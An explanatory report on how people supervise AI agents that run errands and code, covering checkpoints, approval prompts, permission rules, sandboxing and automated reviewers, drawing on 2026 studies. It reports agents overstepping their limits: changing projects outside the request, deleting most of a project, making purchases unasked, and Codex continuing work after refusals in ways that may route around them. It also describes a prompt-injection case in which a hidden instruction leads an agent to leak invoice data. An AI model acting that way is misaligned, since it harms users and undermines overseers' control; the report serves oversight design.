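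Whether users catch an error also depends on how visible it is. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its tests, and sometimes code with a defect the tests didn't detect. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt highly confident. They either ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem or misread the evidence they had. In the York job, the user will hear about a declined card but may miss a confirmation for the wrong weekend, because it looks the same as a successful one.

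A better record might organise the work by what the user wanted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegated tasks that went wrong, proposes grouping an agent's actions under goals and sub-goals instead of listing them in order. For York, that would mean three headings (the room, the calendar entry and the message to Tom) with the current details under each. A user could check those details against their request without reading through forty clicks. The proposal is plausible, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results are a reason to test whether it helps people catch more errors, not only whether they like it.

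### Pausing at checkpoints

Checkpoints are a compromise between watching the agent constantly and checking its work only at the end. To find out where to put them, Zhou and colleagues first observed eight people using three existing agents (Manus, ChatGPT's agent and Browser Use) in 45-minute sessions. The five tasks included planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients for under $20, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, and playing a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the result of the other four. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end. One complained that the agent had wasted time on something far from what the user wanted, and that an earlier pause would have given the user a chance to explain.

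The participants dealt with errors in much the same way, whatever the task or agent:

1. They confirmed, by comparing the final screenshot with the result they wanted.
2. If something was wrong, they diagnosed it, going back to the beginning and inspecting the steps one by one until they found the first mistake.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it how to fix that step.
4. The agent redid the step and everything after it.

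All 40 trials (eight people doing five tasks each) reached the first stage, 35 reached the second and 33 reached the third. In five trials, the participant failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings in which the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which is arguably not an error. In the other three, all from the cooking game, participants could tell that something had gone wrong but not where it had started.

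Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model that places checkpoints so as to minimise the expected time. Suppose the user has verified every step up to i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time to finish the job is

T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σ Qₘ·[Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j.

- C is the time the user needs to confirm the state of the work at step j.
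- P is the probability that every step since i is right, which is the product of the steps' individual probabilities. V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the job if the user then chooses the best next checkpoint, so it is the smallest value of T(j, k) over all later steps k.
- Qₘ is the probability that the first mistake is at step m: all the steps between i and m are right, and m is wrong.
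- Dₘ is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, Kₘ the time to explain the correction, and Rₘ the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j. The user then knows only that the work is right up to step m − 1, so the calculation starts again from there with V(m − 1).

A program solves this by working backwards from the last step, where there is always a check. It can leave out Kₘ, because the user has to explain each correction no matter when they find the mistake.

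The model rests on the assumptions that a result is clearly right or wrong, that a mistake spoils everything after it, and that the user doesn't know the task well enough to go straight to the faulty step. A grocery list fits these assumptions better than the choice of a hotel, where there may be no single right answer. Another assumption is that a user who inspects a wrong step will recognise it, which didn't always happen in the 40 trials.

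### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the checkpoints with 48 people from a university community. They used a simulated agent with fixed speeds and planted errors so that chance differences between runs wouldn't distort the comparison. The errors came from real agents' failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock. The three tasks were shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and the cooking game (16 steps). The model used an assumed accuracy per step of 87.5% for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for the cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end.

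Tasks took 13.54% less time on average with checkpoints (228.86 seconds instead of 264.70). The reduction was largest for shopping (17.44%) and smallest for image editing (7.46%). Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because people only had to think about the latest steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most did not find the pauses disruptive.

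Checkpoints cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The earlier a mistake comes, the more work is built on it and has to be redone. This supports putting a checkpoint soon after the agent has interpreted the request, for example when it has filled in the dates but not yet compared any hotels.

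The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every trial in the comparison contained an error. Each participant also did one separate trial without an error, so that they wouldn't always expect a mistake. When an agent makes no mistakes, a checkpoint can only add time. At the assumed accuracy, the shopping agent would complete all eight steps correctly about 34% of the time (0.875⁸), so checkpoints would save no time in roughly a third of real runs. Agents have also become more accurate since Zhou and colleagues chose these figures.

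How time is measured also matters. The agent's own work made up 78% of the total time, and participants sat through it. A user who cooks dinner while the agent works loses little of that time, but a checkpoint that comes up in the meantime leaves the agent idle until the user returns. For that user, one well-placed pause may be better than several, even if the model's recommended number is higher.

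### A two-step example

A simple calculation shows when checkpoints save time. Suppose a job has two steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Every confirmation, inspection and redone step takes one unit of time. The example leaves out correction time, and the user keeps the same arrangement after a mistake.

If the user checks each step separately, let S be the expected cost of getting one step right. The user always pays one unit to confirm it. With probability 1 − p it is wrong, which costs one unit to inspect, one to redo, and then S again for the new attempt:

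S = 1 + (1 − p)(2 + S), so S = (3 − 2p)/p.

At 90% accuracy, S is 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33, and the two steps together cost 2.67 units.

If the user checks only at the end, let E be the expected cost of the whole job. The user again pays one unit to confirm. If the first step is wrong, the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the job starts over, which costs 3 + E. If only the second step is wrong, the user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the user has just that step left to verify, which costs 3 + S. Together:

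E = 1 + (1 − p)(3 + E) + p(1 − p)(3 + S).

At 90% accuracy, E comes to 1.88 units, so a single check at the end is clearly cheaper.

| Accuracy per step | Check each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.00 | 8.50 |
| 61.8% | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 90% | 2.67 | 1.88 |
| 99% | 2.06 | 1.08 |

The two arrangements take the same amount of work when p² + p = 1, which gives an accuracy of about 62%. Below that, the agent makes so many mistakes that catching them before it builds on them saves more work than the extra check adds. Above it, the check adds more work than it saves, because it takes one unit every time but usually finds nothing wrong, and it prevents repeated work less often as the agent improves.

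Longer jobs also need more checks when accuracy is lower. In a simulated 16-step image-editing job, Zhou and colleagues' model placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell quickly once accuracy passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. When the researchers made four steps in the middle less reliable, the checks clustered around them. A user who knows an agent often struggles with a certain booking site should therefore check its work there, even if it is dependable elsewhere.

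### Why saving time is not enough

This argument for fewer checkpoints holds only if the agent can fix a mistake just by redoing the step. The two-step example assumes that redoing any step takes one unit. Suppose the first step is paying $400 for a non-refundable room and the second is writing to Tom. At 99% accuracy, leaving the check to the end saves about one unit, perhaps ten seconds. But there is still a 1% chance that the agent books the wrong room, and the user would then have to pay for a second one.

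Checking after each step would not help much either. In the model, a checkpoint comes after the step it verifies, so the user would learn about the wrong room after the agent had paid for it but before it wrote to Tom. The agent therefore still needs to ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, as a checkout page does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model count money, distress and risk as well as time, and that high-stakes actions have mandatory checkpoints however accurate the agent seems. For those actions, the rule for when to ask, which weighs the expected loss against the burden of asking, is a better guide than a model that measures only time saved.

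### How people supervise in practice

So far, most evidence about everyday supervision comes from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it in real time and reviewed its work afterwards. Much of this effort went into preventing mistakes.

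Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, give some idea of how common each habit is. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose several answers:

- 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works.
- 52.3% check the result when it has finished.
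- 50.5% set limits in advance.
- 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring.
- 30.8% review its changes step by step.

The same person may do all of these on different days. About 70% pay closer attention when the work is important or risky, and about 32% relax once the agent has performed reliably several times. Deadlines also matter. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something would test whether the agent's code worked and send it off without reading it. Another asked an agent to change only one project but had given it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. This broke no access rule, so only someone who looked at the work could have noticed.

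These are people's own accounts of their habits, from volunteers who may have stronger views than most. Company records avoid the problem of memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code up to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

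Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. This fits the figures and what Salerno and colleagues heard from practitioners. But Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. And the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes passed without an interruption.

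Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Someone using an agent to book a hotel might likewise interrupt to add new information rather than a correction, such as that one guest can't manage stairs.

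The agent also creates checkpoints by asking questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These questions mean the user doesn't have to watch for when to step in, but they cover only what the agent identifies as uncertain.

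People seem to keep more control over what to do than over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier judged that users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each user message set off around ten agent actions. Reviewing a plan suits this division of labour better than approving every action.

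All these records describe Claude Code before August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing manual approval with automated review as the default on most of its subscription plans. Newer users may therefore never start out by approving each action, and so may miss that chance to learn what the agent tends to get wrong.

### How far the evidence from coding applies to errands

Software is unusually easy to supervise. A programmer can run the code, test it and compare it with the old version before anyone else uses it, and can usually restore an earlier version of the files. Anthropic cautions that supervision may develop differently in fields where the work is harder to check. A user can't test a hotel booking before it is made, and in the York job the user can't be sure of reversing two of the eight steps, the payment and the email. By comparison, only 0.8% of the actions in a broad sample of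 Anthropic's business traffic, about half of it software work, appeared irreversible. Letting the agent run and stepping in later, as programmers tend to do, is therefore riskier for errands.

People who use agents for personal errands also get less practice. Someone who books four weekends away a year will not reach 750 sessions with a travel-booking agent, and has no professional reason to learn its weaknesses. Anthropic infers from its records that users get better at interrupting, but these users may never develop that skill, or may develop it only for frequent errands such as the weekly groceries.

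In other ways, errands are easier to check. Among coding sessions that ran into trouble, those in which the user seemed to know the task well, regardless of programming skill, ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Nearly everyone has this kind of knowledge about their own weekend plans. They know which day they want to arrive and whether Tom is coming, so they can spot a wrong date without training, as long as they can see it.

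Of the findings from programming, those about attention probably carry over best to other tasks, where people can also skim a long log, trust a sensible-looking process or overlook an error that raises no alarm. The smaller studies of pizza orders, aquarium passes and online shops found similar lapses. Each involved 12 to 22 people, mostly in laboratory conditions and with nobody's own money at stake, so they can't show how often such lapses happen at home.

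For the York job, these results favour a short plan that includes the dates, followed by one pause when the booking form is complete. The user would not need to watch the searches in between, but at the pause they should check the form itself and not only the agent's description of it.

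## Approving purchases, messages and deletions

After the agent completes the booking form for York, it has to get the user's approval before it pays. The approval prompt protects the user only if it shows enough to reveal a mistake and the user reads it. In several experiments from 2026, people approved many actions that they should have refused.

Most people want an agent to ask before it buys. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. In the paper's own study, fifteen people played shoppers and hotel guests described in short profiles and judged how much an agent could do in 270 cases. Most judgments were "confirm first". People became more cautious when a purchase was final, when the price was out of line,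 or when the product page didn't answer the shopper's main concern. When the evidence was weak, a warning that stock was running out made them even more cautious.

Sixteen AI models given similar cases often made the purchase, sometimes after noting that the evidence was missing. Their instructions made this more likely by describing the user as someone who didn't want to be contacted unless necessary. But many real users would give an agent the same instruction, so the model's judgement is a poor basis for deciding when to ask for approval.

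### What a prompt has to show

The user needs six pieces of information to judge an action. The table shows them for the two risky steps of the York job and for a deletion the agent might propose while it is in the mailbox.

| What the user needs to know | Paying for the hotel | Writing to Tom | Deleting old booking emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The room and the dates, with days of the week | The full text Tom will receive | How many emails, with a list |
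| Recipient | The company that takes the money | Tom's address and anyone copied in | Nobody |
| Total price | The full charge, with taxes and extras | None | None |
| Data disclosed | Name, contact details, card | The travel plans and any attachment | None |
| Can the user undo it? | Until the cancellation deadline | No | Only while the emails are in the bin |
| Did the request call for it? | Yes, apart from any extras | Yes | No |

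A request to approve a purchase must state the price as an amount. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), which sets out what a customer service agent should disclose, counts the sum, the timing and any irreversible effect as consequences, and treats naming the payment method as not enough. It also gives credit for showing a customer's current and new address together. A prompt to move a calendar entry could do the same with the old and new times.

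Prompts often leave out whether the user can reverse the action. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% of the software practitioners they surveyed were less likely to allow an agent to delete files. A permanent deletion is much more serious than one that is easy to undo, so they recommend that the prompt show whether and how the user can recover the item.

A user can request an action without specifying every detail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. An approval prompt should therefore separate what the user specified from what the agent filled in. If the user asks to message Tom and has two contacts with that name, the prompt should show that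 the agent chose one of them.

A poor prompt for the hotel might look like this:

> The agent wants to use your hotel booking app. Allow this action?
>
> Buttons: Allow, Always allow, Deny

A better one, for an invented hotel, would be:

> Pay $372 for this room?
>
> - Minster Lane Hotel, York. One double room for one guest, Friday 14 May to Sunday 16 May (two nights).
> - $372 in total, charged today to your card ending 4417. This includes $24 for breakfast, which you did not ask for.
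> - The hotel will receive your name, email address and phone number.
> - Free cancellation until 6 p.m. on Tuesday 11 May. After that, you pay the full price.
> - You asked for "a hotel in York for the weekend of 15 May". The agent chose the hotel and the Friday arrival.
>
> Buttons: Book, Book without breakfast, Change something, Don't book

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts that ask "Allow this action?" with no context leave users "essentially guessing", and most prompts in real products show little more than a raw command on one line. The "Always allow" button makes this worse, because one hurried click sets a standing rule.

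The better version takes longer to read, so it suits a payment but is far too long for a web search. The message to Tom needs less explanation, because the text and the address are most of what matters. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a version of OpenClaw that sent emails without first showing them to the students, proposes short labels that say why a step needs approval. It leaves later experiments to test whether such labels help.

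A refusal also needs a clear meaning. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want agents to let users reject either a single action or a whole approach. In the York job, "Don't book" could mean that the user dislikes this hotel or no longer wants to travel, and an agent that misreads it might book a different hotel for a cancelled trip.

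### Yan's experiment

Ting Yan tested how well people without a software background stop an agent from doing too much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, first released in August 2026, reports on 113 US participants whom Yan recruited online and paid $10 each. They supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody requested.

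Participants supervised the assistant in one of three ways:

- Thirty-four people allowed or refused every action.
- Forty-four people had help from an automated reviewer. Before the study, an AI model had judged each action once, letting eight through and referring ten to the participant. The ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- Thirty-five people set their own standing rules. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

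All the prompts described the action in the same plain way, with the recipient, the amount or the data involved. They did not show whether the action was part of the assigned task, so participants had to work that out.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, with any rule setting | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
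| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach blocked per person, out of 7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Overreach carried out per person, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who set their own rules let through, on average, about 1.4 more overreaching actions than people who were asked to approve every action, and about one more than people with automated review. This is surprising because people who decide in advance have time to think and aren't in the middle of a task.

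### Why the standing rules did worst

Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and triggered approval prompts for the other 199. Participants approved 133 of those (66.8%), so 148 overreaching actions went ahead, about nine-tenths of them with explicit approval.

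If these participants had approved only 40.3% of the 199 prompts, the same rate as people who were asked to approve every action, about 80 actions would have gone through. With the 15 that ran automatically, the total would have been 95, or 2.7 per person, slightly better than the other group's 2.8. The difference between the two groups therefore came from how often people approved the prompts.

The 66.8% figure is a little misleading on its own, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, and they may have been the most cautious. But of all 245 overreaching actions, including those the rules handled, 60% went ahead, so missing refusals can't explain most of the gap.

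Yan couldn't establish why people approved so much more after setting rules. Fatigue during the session is unlikely to explain it, since they saw fewer prompts than the people who were asked to approve every action. They may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask them why.

The pattern held for every one of the seven actions:

| Overreaching action | Approved by people approving every action | Approved with automated review | Approved under own "ask" rules |
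|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

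Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Calling the airport is helpful and does little harm, and a traveller may decide they want a lounge pass after all. Excluding the airport call, the approval rates are about 32%, 40% and 61%, so the call doesn't account for the difference.

Other approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages to fill in details. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later chose an "ask" rule and received a prompt for that kind of action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but 17 of the 35 people gave such an approval at least once.

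Choosing "ask" was still reasonable for three of the four categories, because they included necessary actions as well as overreach, and "never" rules blocked 11 of the necessary ones. In the fourth category, private information, every action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything necessary. Participants didn't know this when they set the rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

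An "ask" rule only postpones a decision. For York, the user could set "never" for bank records and public posts, which the job doesn't need, and keep "ask" for the necessary payments and messages. Yan suggests that an interface could show examples of the actions an "ask" rule would send to the user for approval, and could propose narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to a particular person. Salerno and colleagues note that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or in a hurry, which is a reason for caution about proposing rules this way. Yan's version at least requires the user to confirm the new rule.

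### Time, control and the limits of the experiment

Setting rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but it didn't clearly save time. The estimated saving compared with approving everything was 12.9 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Users only have to set the rules once, so rules might save more time over several weeks.

Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements. None of their five ratings, which included effort and understanding, differed reliably between the rules and the other two arrangements. People who had let through an average of 4.2 overreaching actions felt about as much in control as people who had let through an average of 2.8. A company therefore can't show that its permission settings protect people by asking them whether they feel in control.

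The experiment also gave the rules an advantage they wouldn't have in a real product, because a researcher had checked each action's category. A real system needs a classifier to assign the categories. Yan separately tested a language model that classified 120 tools by their names, descriptions and expected inputs. It agreed with human reviewers on the main kind of action for 90% of the tools, but its full set of labels matched theirs for only 72.5%.

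When Yan simulated "never" rules, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The classifier was also inconsistent. When it judged ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them more than one action label. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

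The results come from one researcher's simulation, which lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. People might read prompts more carefully if a real payment card were involved, or less carefully at home, where most prompts are harmless. Seven of the 18 actions in the simulation were overreach, which is probably far more than a decent agent would produce.

A more technical problem is that after assigning people at random, Yan recruited more people only for the group with standing rules, because it was too small. These later recruits may have differed from the other participants. Without them, the group had only 16 people, but the result was similar. Those 16 blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything, compared with 20.1 points in the full sample.

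The experiment is good evidence that broad rules full of "ask" protect people less than a prompt for every action, but only suggestive evidence that they protect people less than automated review. An experiment that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance, so statisticians apply a stricter standard. The difference between standing rules and approving every action met that standard, but the 14.5-point difference between standing rules and automated review did not.

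### Approval fatigue and prompts that explain nothing

Yan's session was too short to show how people respond after hundreds of prompts. The best measurements of that come from programmers. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

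The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Anthropic also sells an automated reviewer that replaces these prompts. But the decline within sessions matches what programmers report. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One said that after a run of similar requests, "I stopped caring". Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

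Many programmers turn off permission prompts. In Anthropic's figures from 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly two-thirds of users had bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that would let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the actions went ahead on automatic approval, often because the user had switched on a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems.

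Even a careful reader can miss what an action will do if the approval prompt is uninformative. A programmer who approves the command "python3 setup.py" sees an ordinary installation step, but the command runs any code in that file, including code someone has hidden there. In another case, a prompt displayed a long line of code that would change one word in a file. The user could read the whole line and still not know what it would do, and the prompt also offered to stop asking about the editing command it used.

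When approval prompts are frequent and hard to understand, reading them brings little benefit, so people stop reading them or turn them off. One user switched off a programming tool's delete protection to let the agent clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of reports of actual or demonstrated harm involved loss that nobody could fully repair, counting only reports where they could tell whether recovery was possible.

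These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. Weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model's own mistakes to 168, so users were not the most common cause. Programming also has problems that errands mostly lack, because a prompt to approve a hotel booking can be in plain English and a code command usually isn't. A personal agent that operates the screen is more like a programming agent, because its clicks are just as hard to read as code.

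Zhong and colleagues prefer fewer approval prompts. Their experimental file system lets an agent work freely but keeps its changes separate until the user reviews them together. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. Delaying review works because the original files stay intact. An email draft offers similar protection, but a hotel payment has no draft stage.

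### Prompts that add up the earlier steps

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately and still mislead if the problem lies in an earlier step. Suppose the user says, "Write to Tom about York, but don't tell him what I paid." The agent saves the hotel's confirmation as a file, attaches it to a message and asks to send it. The message is addressed to Tom and its text doesn't mention money, but the attachment shows the price.

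*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a prompt for cases where each of an agent's steps is allowed but together they do what the user prohibited. In its example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor.

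The proposed prompt, which they call a Cumulative Consent Ledger, has four parts:

1. It quotes the user's original restriction, so that nobody has to remember it.
2. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of the agent's calls and not from the agent's description.
3. It states in one place what the action and the earlier steps add up to. For York, this might be: "The attachment is your hotel confirmation, which includes the price."
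4. It links that statement to the steps behind it, so that the user can check them, and shows any gap in the record as a gap.

A separate monitoring program tracks where each file came from. If the agent uses files z₁ to zₖ to write a new file z′, the new file inherits all their sources, so L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ), where L(z) is the set of sources for file z. If one of the original files contains a private price, the program treats the new file as possibly containing it too, even if the agent renamed the file or left the price out. This causes some false alarms but avoids losing track of private data.

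Hossain and colleagues tested the idea with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Every volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's restriction.

| Kind of prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
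| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The new prompt, with the same facts reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when the full log replaced the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the new prompt organised the same facts. The second reduction is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimate was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

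The new prompt also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the new prompt. One sentence may be too short to explain how a price got from an email into a summary and then into an attachment. Volunteers found both of the fuller prompts much more demanding than the short one. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave volunteers a good reason to stay alert that someone who sees one bad request in a hundred doesn't have.

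The prompt also depends on the monitoring program. In a separate test, the program flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When parts of the record were missing, it detected only about 64% of the violations that built up over several steps. Records could easily be incomplete for a personal agent that works across a mailbox, a booking site and a phone, since no single program may have access to everything. The user might then trust a summary that looks authoritative but omits the reason to refuse an action.

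### Whether approval is still worth having

Despite these failure rates, approval prompts have some use beyond shifting the blame to the user, because people in these experiments did distinguish between good and bad requests. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action allowed about 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach. Anyone clicking without reading would have allowed both at the same rate. Participants were also much more willing to allow a call to the airport than a public post about their travels.

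A prompt can also be worthwhile when users miss most errors, provided the errors are expensive. In the earlier example, an agent that is right 98% of the time books a $400 non-refundable room, so the expected loss is $8. If users catch 45% of mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with a short description, asking saves $3.60 on average. At the 76% they caught with the new prompt, it saves about $6. Even at the 5% that Anthropic's testers caught after 50 prompts, asking would save 40 cents, more than the assumed ten-cent value of the user's attention.

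At the same three catch rates, a prompt for a $12 insurance policy saves about 11, 18 and 1 cents, so it is barely worth answering. The catch rates come from different tasks, so they are only rough guides to a hotel booking, but the savings on the expensive room are large enough to leave a wide margin for error.

The better prompt took volunteers about 17 seconds longer to read than a short description, and on the $400 room it would save an extra $2.47. Few people value 17 seconds that highly, so the extra reading is worthwhile for a purchase of that size. Over thirty small purchases, though, it would take more than eight minutes, and most people would stop reading long before the end.

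The objection is much stronger against using approval as the only safeguard, or requiring it before every action. Anthropic promotes automated review as a remedy for fatigue, but says it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to computer systems. The same reasoning applies to payments and permanent deletions, but they need careful review, which people can manage only a few times a day.

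In the York job, the payment and the email to Tom deserve that care. If the agent also asks to delete old booking emails, the user can refuse at once, since the job doesn't require deleting anything.

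## Letting software approve some actions in the user's place

Designers can save the user's attention for the payment and the email to Tom by removing the other prompts from the York job. To do this, they can confine the agent to an area where mistakes do little harm, have ordinary code enforce fixed rules, or have an automated reviewer refer only doubtful actions to the user.

### Confining the agent

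Sandboxing lets an agent work freely inside a closed-off area and controls what crosses the boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this works in Claude Code. The operating system stops the agent from changing files outside the project folder, and a separate program limits which internet addresses it can reach. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open internet access could leak files, and one with access to every file could break out of the sandbox.

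Confining the agent to a closed-off area reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use. That figure does not measure accidents, and it comes from programming, where most of the work is on files inside one folder. Confinement suits errands less well, because a booking is useless unless the agent can send it outside the closed-off area.

For the York trip, the area might contain a read-only copy of that weekend's calendar, a separate travel calendar and a browser with no saved logins. The agent could check the dates, compare hotels, fill in the form and later add the stay to the travel calendar, all without asking. It would still have to ask before paying, opening the mailbox, looking up Tom's address and sending the message. The user would see four prompts instead of eight, and perhaps another if the booking site is not on the approved list.

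Anthropic calls confinement safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company still favours fixed limits over relying only on prompts or the model's own judgement. But it has had to revise its designs after failures at the boundaries and along permitted routes out.

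### Fixed rules

In the York example, fixed rules enforced by ordinary code could let the agent read the calendar for 14–16 May, search the web, fill in forms, read mail from the booking site, look up Tom and add a calendar entry with no guests. The user would still get two prompts, one for the payment and one for the email.

The user could remove the payment prompt as well, by having code approve any refundable room in York that costs under $400 and has a Friday arrival. The code would then reject any Saturday arrival, while a tired person might approve one. But it would do so only because the user had thought to include the arrival day in the rule.

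In practice, people often write rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, by June 2026, written a rule allowing some commands. It also found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. Claude Code now suspends these broad rules while its automated reviewer is on, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

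### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can handle requests that nobody has turned into exact conditions. In the design that Anthropic published for Claude Code, an action passes through up to three stages:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, along with any that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the programmer can inspect and reverse them later.
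3. A second AI model checks everything else. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged.

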